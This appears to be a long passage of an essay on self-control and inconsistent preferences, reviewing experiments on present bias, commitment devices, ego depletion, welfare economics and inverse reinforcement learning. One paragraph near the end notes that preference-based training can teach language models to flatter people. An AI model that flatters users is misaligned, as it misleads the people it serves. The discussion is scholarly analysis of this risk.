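Frankfurt can reply that wholeheartedness permits regret and mixed feelings, as long as the person is clear about where he stands. This narrows the disagreement, but the young man may not be clear even about that, and if the values are incommensurable, no amount of thought will settle the matter. Frankfurt can also point out that a divided person may do nothing, or keep undoing what he has done. The young man can avoid this danger by forming an intention. If he decides to stay and keeps to his decision, he has settled what to do without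 settling which of the two he cares about more. Wholeheartedness therefore seems a better ideal for the unwilling addict, who on reflection rejects one of his desires, than for someone who on reflection endorses both.

Inner conflict may also be part of becoming a different person. Rajagopalan draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's work on aspiration, the process of trying to acquire values one doesn't yet fully have. Someone who wants to learn to appreciate French noir films may be bored by them for months, and she might never begin if she insisted on having no inner conflict from the start.

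The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman go further in their account of "inclusive rationality", which Rajagopalan discusses. They count people as rational even if they never resolve their inner conflicts. But their definition permits so much that Rajagopalan asks whether any action could count as irrational under it. Such a broad standard therefore gives ambivalence only weak support. The argument from plural values is stronger because it explains why ambivalence could be the right response in some situations and the wrong one in others. The diner has no similar reason to feel torn about the burger if only a craving draws her to it.

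A complete ranking doesn't exclude ambivalence either. Suppose the young man came to judge that staying with his mother was slightly better. He would then have the kind of preference that decision theory requires, and he would know what to do. He could still endorse both causes and wish he had been able to fight.

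## What studies find about human self-control

To observe a preference reversal, a researcher has to offer someone the same options twice, once in advance and once when one of them is immediate. For a long time, most researchers did this with money. But a person who takes $10 today doesn't have to spend it today, and a person who waits for $11 can borrow in the meantime, so their choices may reveal little about when they want to enjoy what the money buys.

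### Putting off work

In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) studied choices about tedious work, which is unpleasant while people are doing it. About a hundred students in Berkeley chose how to divide jobs, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates. They chose once in advance and again on the first date, when the work was about to start. A companion experiment used payments of money instead of work.

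When the work was imminent, the students postponed more of it than they had planned. In the quasi-hyperbolic formula, a β of 1 means no reversals, and economists call a β below 1 present bias. The students' average β was about 0.9 for work and 0.97 for money.

A β of 0.9 is a fairly small departure from the ideal. Suppose someone with a δ of 0.8 per day can have a smaller reward on one day or 100 units three days later. In advance, she prefers to wait if the smaller reward is below 51.2 units. Once it is immediate, she prefers to wait only if it is below 46.1, so her preference reverses only if the smaller reward is between these two figures. With the β of 0.5 from the earlier illustration, it would reverse for anything between 25.6 and 51.2. The average student would be tempted mainly when the decision was already close, though a few students could reverse much more often than the average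 suggests.

Other researchers have also found present bias, but less consistently. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) collected 220 estimates from 28 articles in which participants divided a budget between an earlier and a later date. Participants were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely, and there were signs that researchers had reported present bias somewhat more readily than its absence. The type of reward explained the most variation. The difference between reward types became weaker when Imai and colleagues corrected for selective reporting, so the contrast between money and work is less secure than the Berkeley experiment suggests.

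Some experiments with money may also have missed present bias because their earliest payments were not immediate. Researchers often delay the earliest payment slightly so that it is no easier to collect than the later ones. In *How Soon is Now*, an experiment with 494 people in Kenya, some same-day payments arrived by mobile phone right after the session and others at the close of business. Present bias appeared only with the immediate payments, for which β was between 0.90 and 0.92. Imai and colleagues also found that such delays affected the estimates from studies of money.

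Present bias may also depend on whether a choice is certain to count. Experimenters commonly ask for many decisions and carry out one at random, so a participant who chooses to put off work knows that her choice will probably not take effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing both two days ahead and just before starting. They showed far more present bias when the decision was certain to take effect. This result comes from a single working paper, but if other researchers replicate it, the usual estimates of present bias are too low, since the saver's choice in the shop is certain to count.

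These experiments show preference reversals, but a reversal counts as temptation only if the person later returns to her earlier preference. Someone who postpones her transcription on Monday may be content with that decision the following week.

### Paying to be bound

A person who foresees that she will change her mind might want to commit herself in advance, as a sophisticated agent would. The Berkeley students could choose whether their advance decisions or their later ones were more likely to count. When this choice was free, more than half preferred the advance decisions, and those who had shown more present bias were more likely to do so. But hardly any of the students would pay even 25 cents for it.

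*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, a 2006 paper by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, reports a field experiment with larger stakes. A bank in the Philippines offered 710 clients an account called SEED, which locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, so a client with stable preferences had no reason to want it. Even so, 202 clients (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among the clients who got the offer than in a control group. The group that got the offer includes everyone who turned the account down, so the difference can't have arisen just because keen savers chose to open one. Women whose survey answers showed a preference reversal were especially likely to sign up.

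SEED stopped people from taking money out but didn't oblige them to put any in. *When Commitment Fails*, a 2020 paper by the economist Anett John, reports a test of a stricter account, also in the Philippines. Clients agreed to pay regular instalments and chose their own penalty for stopping. Savings rose substantially on average, but 55% of the clients defaulted and paid the penalty. John suggests that many of them had chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour. If the saver would give up £20 to have the coat today, she will still buy it when the penalty is £5, leaving her with no savings and £5 less than if she had never signed. The people who seemed most aware of their self-control problems were less likely to open the account, perhaps because they realised it was too weak for them.

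These clients were somewhere between naive and sophisticated. They saw that they needed a penalty, but they underestimated their problem and picked one that didn't work. This is arguably worse than not knowing about the problem, since they paid for a remedy and still had the problem.

It is also unclear how many people who accept such contracts want to be bound. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and her colleagues report offering commitment contracts to 1,248 gym members, many of whom accepted and went to the gym more often as a result. But about half of the people who took a contract to exercise more also took one that penalised them for going too often, and it is hard to think of a good reason for wanting both. Carrera and her colleagues conclude that people partly misjudged what the contracts were worth to them.

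The gym study found little connection between taking a contract and being present-biased or expecting to be. Demand for the contracts fell among members who were given information that made them more aware of the problem. This conflicts with the Berkeley result, perhaps because the contracts differed. The students could compare their own two decisions about a specific task, whereas the gym members had to guess how often they would want to exercise over several weeks. In any case, signing a contract doesn't show that someone has a self-control problem. Gul and Pesendorfer's model gives another reason to sign, and people may also sign by mistake.

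### How often people give in

Outside such experiments, people mostly rely on resisting temptation. In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) gave pocket computers to 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany. The devices beeped seven times a day for a week, and each time the participants reported any desire they had felt in the last half hour, how far it conflicted with their goals, whether they had tried to resist it, and whether they had acted on it.

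Participants reported 7,827 desires, most often to eat, sleep or drink. Slightly more than half of the desires conflicted with no goal, and only about a fifth conflicted strongly. Participants tried to resist 42% of their desires. They acted on about 70% of the desires they didn't try to resist, but only 17% of those they did try to resist. This means they tried to resist about 7% of all their desires but acted on them anyway (17% of 42%).

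By this measure, people are much better at self-control than the usual examples suggest. The figure may be too low, because people who gave in after a brief struggle might not remember struggling. The researchers also didn't assign people to resist particular temptations, so some of the gap between 70% and 17% may have other causes. Nearly three quarters of the participants were students, whose temptations may differ from those of people with debts or addictions.

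The figures also don't measure akrasia, because participants said whether a desire conflicted with a goal, not whether they thought it best to act on the desire. A woman who naps instead of studying may have reasonably decided that she needs the sleep.

Self-control varied considerably with the strength of the desire, what people were doing and who was with them. Participants acted on about 26% of the strongest desires they resisted, compared with 11% of the weakest. Seeing someone else indulge lowered the rate at which they tried to resist from 38% to 28%. After heavy drinking, resisting made little difference, since they acted on 55% of the desires they resisted and 66% of those they didn't. A discount rate doesn't account for any of these differences, or for the addict's craving during the television programme.

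### The cost of a temptation refused

People may suffer from a temptation even when they resist it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's example, a diner orders salad but would pay to keep burgers off the menu. Séverine Toussaert looked for such people in a laboratory experiment, published in 2018 as *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*.

Her participants had to do a tedious task while tempted to read a story. Beforehand, they ranked three options: doing the task with no story available, having the choice, and having the story. She then used a random draw to decide which option each of them got, so some who had wanted the story removed still faced the choice. Between a quarter and a third ranked no story first and the choice second, as the model predicts for someone who expects to resist, but only with effort. Nearly all of those in this group who then faced the choice left the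 story unread, as they had expected.

These participants made a plan and kept to it, so their behaviour alone would not distinguish them from the ideal agent. The only sign of conflict was that they would rather not have had the option. Toussaert's method can't establish that they felt a struggle, since they may only have found the offer distracting, like the diner who hates the smell of frying. It does show that people who never give in can still benefit from having a temptation taken away.

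Milyavskaya and Inzlicht, in *What's So Great About Self-Control*, found signs that temptation is tiring even when people don't resist it. For a week, 159 first-year students at McGill University answered questions on their phones five times a day. The students felt slightly more mentally exhausted when they had tried harder to resist a desire. They also felt more exhausted when the temptation was stronger, however hard they had tried to resist it. This fits poorly with Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, in which the self-control cost is zero for a person who takes the most tempting option. One explanation is that deciding whether to give in is itself tiring. Another, which the data can't rule out, is that tired people feel temptations more strongly.

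Conflict also seems to reduce the pleasure of giving in. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel, Friese and colleagues, 2026) combined four studies of this kind, with 559 participants and about 32,000 reports. People tended to be happier at moments when they were acting on a desire. This association was weaker when the desire conflicted more with their goals, but it didn't disappear.

### Does willpower run out?

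The University of Chicago's *Study finds lure of entertainment, work hard for people to resist* describes a companion paper in which Hofmann and his colleagues found that the more often and more recently people had resisted desires, the less successful they were at resisting the next one. This could be because resisting is tiring, in which case a person who has resisted all day may give in at night. But some days are harder than others, and on those days people would resist more and fail more even if resisting didn't tire them.

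Laboratory experiments can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to use self-control or not. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, and they called its exhaustion ego depletion. In a typical experiment, half the participants do a task that demands self-control and half do an easier version, then everyone does a second task that demands self-control. According to Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory*, an earlier meta-analysis put the average effect at d = 0.62, where d is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the easier condition would do better on the second task than one from the demanding condition about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

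Larger experiments then failed to find anything like this. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource* reports that in 2016, 24 laboratories tested more than 2,100 people and did not reproduce the effect. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that researchers had seldom used that project's task. Vohs then helped lead a larger project, described in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), for which specialists in depletion proposed the tasks. For example, some participants crossed out certain letters in a text, under instructions that varied in difficulty, and then worked on unsolvable puzzles.

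*A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) found a small effect using the Stroop task, in which people see the name of one colour printed in another and have to name the ink colour. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (2025), Dang, Xiao and colleagues argued that the first task, which is meant to deplete self-control, has to be intense. They used a thirty-to-forty-minute antisaccade task, in which people have to look away from something that appears suddenly.

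| Project | Participants | Effect (d) | How often the less depleted person does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 1,775 in 12 laboratories | 0.10 | 53% |
| Vohs and colleagues | 3,531 in 36 laboratories | 0.06 | 52% |
| Dang and colleagues | Several laboratories and online | 0.31 to 0.35 | 59–60% |

Vohs and colleagues found no statistically significant effect, and their data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of about 0.30. This analysis excluded 30% of the participants under rules set in advance. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08, which was just statistically significant but still too small to matter much for everyday decisions such as when to go shopping.

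*The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, a defence of the theory by a researcher who worked on it, criticises the organisers of the first replication for wanting something fast, even though depletion is a kind of fatigue. The results of Dang and colleagues support this criticism, as does an exploratory finding by Vohs and colleagues that the effect was larger among participants who felt more tired. However, *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* (2025) again found no evidence of depletion.

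The most likely explanation is that long, demanding work makes people worse at further demanding work. This is unsurprising, and much weaker than the original theory's claim. Refusing a biscuit at eleven probably has no noticeable effect on whether someone can refuse a cigarette at noon. In the McGill study, students who resisted temptation more than others over the week did not report being more exhausted. A model of the saver might make self-control harder for her after a long day at work, but there is little reason to include a stock of willpower that each small refusal uses up.

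### What people with good self-control do

Psychologists usually measure a person's general self-control with a questionnaire. People with high scores tend to do better in work, health and relationships, but Hofmann and colleagues found that they were no better at resisting temptation. They resisted about 35% of their desires, compared with 42% for people with low scores, and were no more successful when they did resist. Their desires were weaker and conflicted less with their goals. People outside the study who rated the types of desire also judged those of high scorers to be slightly less of a problem, so the high scorers weren't just playing down their conflicts.

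Milyavskaya and Inzlicht studied whether resisting temptation helps people reach their goals. At the start of term, each student named four goals, such as getting a certain grade average or learning French, and 107 students reported their progress at the end. Students who had experienced more temptation during the week of the survey made less progress. How hard they had tried to resist made no detectable difference, and a model without this effect fitted the data over twenty times better.

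Milyavskaya and Inzlicht found that students who faced more temptations were less likely to achieve their goals, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true association could be very large or almost zero. A third of the students had also dropped out of the study by the end of term. The association appeared only in comparisons between students. When the study compared each student's own goals, those that met with fewer temptations were no more likely to be achieved. If temptations got in the way, we would expect them to do most harm to the goals they conflicted with, so some other difference between the students may explain both their temptations and their progress. Milyavskaya and Inzlicht acknowledge this possibility. They also conclude that people should remove temptations from their surroundings, though their study didn't test whether this helps.

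The best-known evidence for the value of resisting temptation is Walter Mischel's marshmallow test, in which young children could have one treat immediately or two if they waited. Children who waited longer did better in later exams. *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, a 2018 paper by Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan, re-examined this link in 918 children from a much more varied sample than Mischel's. Among children whose mothers had no degree, the link between waiting and achievement at fifteen was about half as strong as in the original studies. It fell by another two thirds when the researchers allowed for family background, the home and the child's early abilities. In a follow-up published in 2024, Jessica Sperber and her colleagues found that how long 702 of these participants had waited as children predicted little about them at twenty-six.

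Controlling for early abilities may hide part of what makes waiting useful, because a child who can direct her attention well will probably both wait longer and learn more. The test was also a poor measure of the ability to resist temptation by effort alone. Milyavskaya and Inzlicht point out that the children who succeeded tended to manage the temptation by distracting themselves and not looking at the treat, much as Ulysses might have blocked his ears.

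According to Wenzel and colleagues, the evidence that people with good self-control actively avoid temptation is mixed. In some studies, people with high self-control scores preferred to work in places with fewer distractions, as sophisticated agents would. The data Wenzel and colleagues collected don't show whether participants avoided temptation, because participants reported only how strongly their desires and goals conflicted, and not what they had done to prevent the conflict. For this reason, they changed the name of what they were measuring from "strategic avoidance" to "conflict minimization".

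Their results confirm that people with high scores experience weaker conflicts. These people were not significantly less likely than others to act on desires that conflicted with their goals, but they were more likely to act on desires that didn't. They may be choosing good moments to enjoy themselves, though their greater tendency to act on non-conflicting desires was weaker and not significant in the two datasets the researchers had set aside to check it. One of those datasets came from the same McGill students, so the two papers' evidence about conflict is not fully independent either.

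People can have few conflicts without avoiding temptations. A person who always runs before breakfast may no longer consider staying in bed. Someone may also want her goal so much that the alternatives don't appeal to her. Milyavskaya, Inzlicht and colleagues, in *Saying "No" to Temptation*, found that people who pursued a goal because they wanted to, rather than because they felt they had to, were less tempted away from it but no better at controlling themselves. Advice to avoid the shops would help such a person little, because she can walk through them without wanting anything.

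People with high self-control scores seem to differ from others mainly in what they want at the moment of choice, and much less in how well they resist temptation. This would make them closer to the ideal agent, who has no conflicting desires to overcome, than to McClennen's resolute agent, who acts against such desires. People can reduce these conflicts by arranging to avoid temptation, and SEED shows that this can work for those who haven't managed it on their own. But a saver who takes a different route home on payday to avoid temptation would give the same answers to a study's phone prompts as one who no longer cares about coats, and psychologists don't yet know how many high scorers rely on avoidance.

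## Treating real people as imperfect versions of the ideal agent

The bank in the Philippines let each client decide whether she wanted help with saving. Someone who designs a pension scheme or a tobacco tax has to decide for other people, and so needs some idea of what they really want. Economists traditionally infer this from people's choices, assuming that people choose what they prefer and are better off when they get it. This doesn't work for the saver, who would choose to save on the 1st but spends on the 28th.

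### Purified preferences

Many behavioural economists, who study how people depart from the ideal agent, treat such inconsistent choices as mistakes. They try to work out what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly, and judge policies by how well they satisfy these reconstructed preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification, a phrase they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. This approach uses the ideal agent both as a standard and as a description of something already present in the person.

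The best-known example comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. Customers in a cafeteria tend to pick whatever food the director displays most prominently. She has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein advise her to make the customers better off "as judged by themselves". They mean the judgements customers would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

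Those judgements are sometimes easy to work out. If a household buys its electricity from the more expensive of two suppliers because the tariffs are confusing, it has made a mistake, since the electricity is the same. They are harder to work out in other cases, such as an experiment in which students who already owned a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this which price is the mistake.

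Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as if she had a perfectly rational agent inside her, trapped in a psychological shell. The shell gives the inner agent poor information and carries out its decisions badly, and the economist tries to discover what the inner agent wanted. Nobody claims that people are literally like this. Infante and colleagues object that economists have not explained how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. Behavioural economists set out to replace "Econs", Thaler and Sunstein's name for ideal agents, with realistic human beings, but Infante and colleagues argue that they have ended up describing human beings as faulty Econs.

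The slow, reflective thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2 evolved later than fast, automatic thinking, and seems mainly to help it with difficult problems. An economist who identifies the inner agent with System 2 therefore can't assume that System 2 could produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

Infante and colleagues also imagine a customer, Joe, who takes the cake when it is at the front of the counter and the fruit when the fruit is there. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, plus perfect information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. Suppose SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be, and finds that neither is better overall. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he takes it. His choices can therefore depend on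 the display just as Joe's do.

Someone who thinks that rationality requires complete preferences could insist that SuperReasoner choose a ranking and stick to it. But if SuperReasoner's reasons don't favour either option, the ranking would be arbitrary, and Joe would have no reason to regard it as what he had wanted all along. This argument is strongest when the considerations are finely balanced, but if Joe were diabetic, SuperReasoner would probably take the fruit wherever it was.

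### Which preference is the saver's own?

Thaler and Sunstein's test gives the saver complete self-control. If she still thinks on payday that saving is best, self-control would make her save. But if she now thinks the coat is best, buying it wouldn't be a failure of self-control, because she wouldn't be acting against her judgement. The test then favours saving only if we have already decided that her judgement on the 1st is the right one.

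Economists who use the quasi-hyperbolic formula usually make this decision by setting β to 1 when they assess a person's welfare, which treats the extra weight she gives to the present as an error. They may be right, but the formula only describes her choices. It would fit them equally well if her error were caring too little about the present when she makes her plans.

In *On the Econ within* (2016), Hausman questions Infante and colleagues' criticisms, including the claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis. He thinks we can sometimes identify such preferences from ordinary facts about a person. In his version of the example, Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets, and concludes that Joe really prefers fruit. By the same reasoning,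 the saver really prefers to save, because she wants to at the start of every month and is sorry if she hasn't.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply by adding to the story. Their Joe also values small pleasures, and although he admires resoluteness, he thinks there is a place for spontaneity. In front of the mirror he regrets eating the cake. But if he had arrived at the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit. If we ask him which of these attitudes represents his true self, his answer may depend on whether he is at the mirror or at the counter.

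The saver could be in the same position. At home with her bank statements she regrets buying the coat, but if she had left her card at home, she might have regretted that in the shop. One reason to trust her judgement at home is that she can see there what else she needs the money for. This reason doesn't require an inner agent. However, in the shop she can see how well the coat fits, so each place gives her information that the other doesn't.

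*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) proposes a kind of true preference based on a person's values and connects it with resolute choice. If the saver planned to save because financial security is one of her values, the proposal favours saving. The proposal doesn't apply to every choice, and it would give less guidance if she had merely thought saving sounded sensible. It also gives authority to her earlier commitment, and someone who accepts separability would deny that the commitment has that authority.

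### Coherence without an inner agent

Defenders of purification can avoid the inner agent by appealing to structural rationality, a notion John Broome developed. Structural rationality concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, not how she came to have them. It requires, for example, means-end coherence, which is one of Bratman's norms for plans. On this approach, a person's purified preferences are the ones she would have if we changed her attitudes just enough to make them coherent.

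Fumagalli (2025) makes a similar reply in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He defends the view that people are well off to the extent that they satisfy their informed preferences, and argues that his requirements that preferences be informed and consistent don't concern how they were formed. This seems a good answer to the complaint about psychology, since we can say that someone's accounts would balance if she corrected one entry without supposing that she has a perfect accountant inside her.

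The approach still has to explain why the preferences a person would have if she were coherent should matter to her as she is. Defenders can say these preferences are evidence of what is good for her, even if satisfying them is not what makes her life go well.

A more serious difficulty is that an incoherent person may have several ways to become coherent. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires him to choose the fruit, and intends to take the cake. He could become coherent by changing one intention, either deciding against the cake or giving up trying to stay healthy. We might favour the first change because health is generally good for people. This is reasonable, but it relies on our view of what is good for Joe as well as on his own view.

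If the saver is akratic, she can likewise restore coherence by making the transfer or by giving up her intention to save this month. But if her judgement has changed, her attitudes may be coherent on both days, leaving nothing to repair. We could then fault her only by appealing to a requirement that applies across time, and Bratman and Hedden disagree about whether there is one. An account based on structural rationality therefore does without the inner agent, but it does not identify her true preference.

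In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) proposes a framework for welfare economics that survives the challenges from behavioural economics. As Fumagalli explains, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices between them vary with the circumstances, the framework doesn't rank the options unless some of those choices rest on a demonstrable mistake, such as a belief that conflicts with information she already has. The saver might buy the coat because she is certain she will save twice as much next month, although she has broken that promise on the last six paydays. An economist could then disregard her choice on payday. If she knows that she won't make up the difference, the framework doesn't determine which choice is better for her.

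Inconsistency alone may not show which of a person's choices was a mistake, although this is inconvenient for policymakers. A post on LSE's blog argues that people's basic desires are often vague, so there may be several permissible ways to weigh them. Someone who chooses inconsistently may just be weighing them differently on different occasions, and we need specific evidence, such as a false belief, before we call one of her choices a mistake.

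Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, find no consensus on how to proceed and argue that economists should state which values they rely on. In the saver's case, the conclusion depends on those values. An economist who thinks that what is good for her can't depend on the date has to overrule one of her choices, while one who thinks she is always the best judge has to accept that saving is better for her on the 1st and spending is better on the 28th.

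Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use for purification. An economist who studies where unemployed people live may need to assign each of them one home address, even though some have two and others have none. She can do this without claiming to have discovered their true homes. Similarly, a pension designer can assume that people have consistent preferences for saving to make her model work, but she shouldn't tell savers that the scheme gives them what they really wanted. A savings account that clients are free to refuse, like SEED, needs much less justification.

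### Programs that infer what people want

Computer scientists face the same problem when they want a program to learn someone's goals from her behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program looks for a reward function (a score for each outcome) that would explain what she does. Researchers usually assume that she chooses what scores highest, apart from some random errors. Such a program would infer from the saver's behaviour on several paydays that she values coats more than savings.

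In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman allowed for people who have false beliefs or discount hyperbolically. In one example, a person walks through a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. A naive hyperbolic discounter sets out for the café but goes into a doughnut shop she passes on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to the nearer branch. A sophisticated discounter takes a longer route to the café to avoid passing the doughnuts.

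The program works out which combinations of preferences, beliefs and discounting best explain the route. It can therefore treat a detour that would be pointless for an ideal agent as a sign that the walker finds doughnuts tempting but would rather not eat them. People whom Evans and his colleagues asked to explain choices like these also appealed to systematic departures from ideal behaviour.

This was an important improvement, but the program's conclusions depend on how its designers model the errors. Suppose that buying the coat is worth 100 units to the saver, that saving is worth s units, and that she discounts quasi-hyperbolically with a δ of about 1. She prefers saving on the 1st, so s is more than 100. She buys the coat on payday, so βs is less than 100. Therefore

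100 < s < 100/β.

If β is 0.9, roughly the average for the Berkeley students' work, saving is worth between 100 and 111 units to her. If β is 0.5, it could be worth almost 200. If the program has data only from her paydays, it's also possible that s is below 100 and she has no self-control problem.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann stated the problem in its most general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treated behaviour as the product of a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which represents how she turns her wants into actions. If π is her behaviour in every possible situation, then

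π = p(R).

Many different pairs of p and R give the same π. For the saver, they include these:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To save, mostly | Well, except when she is tempted |
| To do exactly what she does in each situation | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that ignore what she wants |
| To avoid doing what she does | As badly as possible |

More observations won't help, because all four explanations fit everything she would ever do. Preferring simple explanations won't exclude the silly ones either, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that explanations like the last three are close to the simplest possible. A realistic account of human goals and biases is probably more complicated, so a preference for simplicity would count against it.

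They concluded that a program also needs assumptions about what counts as an error, which it can't get from behaviour alone. It might assume that regret usually indicates a mistake. Evans and his colleagues had made such an assumption by treating hyperbolic discounting as a bias rather than as part of what people want. People infer each other's goals all the time, and the result implies that they succeed partly because they already share many assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. Those assumptions may still not be enough, as the example of Joe at the mirror shows.

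In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed that the behaviour of agents such as hyperbolic discounters generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to determine which course of action would be best for them.

The problem also affects language models, which developers often train on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. A common method gives each answer a score and assumes that the chance of someone preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the scores. This in effect treats people as ideal agents who make random errors. If people consistently favour answers that flatter them, the method will count flattery as something they value. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that developers should instead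 aim for standards that suit an AI system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. This avoids the need to find each person's true preferences, but people will still disagree about what a good assistant should do when someone asks for help with a purchase they are likely to regret.

### Professor Procrastinate

Even if we know what someone wants, we can give them bad advice by assuming they will act like an ideal agent. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986) describes Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time to do it. If he accepts, nothing will prevent him from writing the review, but he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, someone less qualified will write an adequate review.

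Suppose a review by the professor is worth 10, a review by someone else is worth 6, and no review is worth 0. According to possibilism, he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course he could take. According to actualism, which Jackson and Pargetter defend, he ought to decline, because accepting would in fact lead to no review, while declining would lead to a review by someone else.

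The main objection to actualism is that it seems to excuse the professor because of his own laziness. A conscientious colleague would have to accept the invitation and write the review, while the professor avoids that obligation by being unreliable. Actualism also has the odd consequence that he ought to accept the invitation and write the review, since doing both would be best, and yet ought not to accept the invitation. Jackson and Pargetter accept this consequence.

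The main objection to possibilism is that if the professor follows its advice to accept the invitation, he will bring about the worst result, because he won't write the review. A possibilist can answer that he will have followed only half of the advice, since he ought to write the review as well. That is a fair criticism of the professor, but the editor will still be left without a review.

The actualist's advice resembles sophisticated choice, because both treat a later failure as a fact to plan around. Possibilism differs from naive choice because a possibilist can predict that the professor won't write the review and still say that he ought to accept, whereas a naive professor wrongly expects to write it. If the professor thinks he will write the review with probability q, accepting has an expected value of 10q. On a version of actualism that uses his own expectations, he should accept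 only if q is more than 60%.

Some philosophers take a middle position by asking what he can ensure now. If a firm resolution today would lead him to write the review, he should make it and accept. If no resolution he could make today would last until the book arrived, he should decline. This seems the most useful advice for him, and it lets us blame him later for not writing a review he could have written.

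### When half of the ideal is worse than none

The professor gets into trouble by doing the first thing an ideal agent would do but not the second. Morton (2005), reviewing Paul Weirich's book *Realistic Decision Theory*, warns that theories of ideal rationality are dangerous because they can require us to do something that will turn out badly unless we follow it with something too hard for us. He compares this to asking "What would Jesus do?", which is often a bad guide because Jesus could safely expose himself to temptations that other people should avoid. Similarly, a real saver would be unwise to copy the ideal saver, who keeps her money where she can reach it at any time.

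Acquiring one of the ideal agent's abilities without the others can also make an agent worse off. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin give an example in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). Someone has a ticket to see one film on any of four Saturdays. The films, in order, are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. She discounts quasi-hyperbolically (β = 0.5, δ = 1), so she halves the value of any film she would have to wait for.

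If she is naive, she skips the first two films because she expects to see the last one, and half of 13 is 6.5, which is more than 3 or 5. On the third Saturday she prefers 8 now to 6.5 later, so she uses the ticket. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would use the ticket on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday she would therefore compare 5 now with half of 8, and go. She foresees that too, so on the first Saturday she compares 3 now with half of 5, and sees the worst film of the four.

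Foresight helps her with an unpleasant task. Suppose that she can see all the films except one, because she has to spend one of the Saturdays writing a report:

| | Ideal agent (β = 1) | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the one film she sees with the ticket | 13 | 8 | 3 |
| Value of the one film she misses for the report | 3 | 13 | 5 |

The naive agent puts the report off until the last week and misses the best film, while the sophisticated agent writes it in the second week. Getting better at predicting herself may or may not help a present-biased person, depending on whether she tends to act too early or too late.

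### Are there rules for imperfect agents?

Weirich tries to adapt expected utility theory to people with limited powers. As Morton explains, Weirich distinguishes a choice, the selection of an act, from a decision, the process that leads to it. If someone has good evidence that the market is about to crash but sells her shares because of an ominous horoscope, her choice may be correct even though her decision is flawed. Weirich also separates recommending a decision from rating it, so he can recommend the best decision someone can make given her mistakes and still rate it as irrational.

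He proposes two rules. An agent who makes mistakes but has few limits on her thinking should correct the relevant mistakes that she can, and then maximise utility. An agent whose powers of thought are also limited should make a reasonable effort to correct them before maximising utility. Some mistakes can't be corrected, such as a bad habit she can't break. Others have since become reasonable. For example, someone might start travelling by train from an irrational fear of flying, and then discover that trains are comfortable.

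Morton doubts that these rules will always give good results. Maximising utility takes effort, and a person might do better by satisficing, which means accepting the first option that is good enough. Weirich would include the effort of thinking in the calculation, so satisficing could itself be the choice that maximises utility. But Morton suggests that it might then be rational to decide early in life never to maximise again.

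Applying the rules also takes skill, because a person has to know which of her mistakes she can correct and how much effort this would take. Morton suspects Weirich would call someone who can't do this incurably irrational, and remarks that such a person is much like you and me. The clients in the Philippines who chose penalties too small to make them save had this difficulty.

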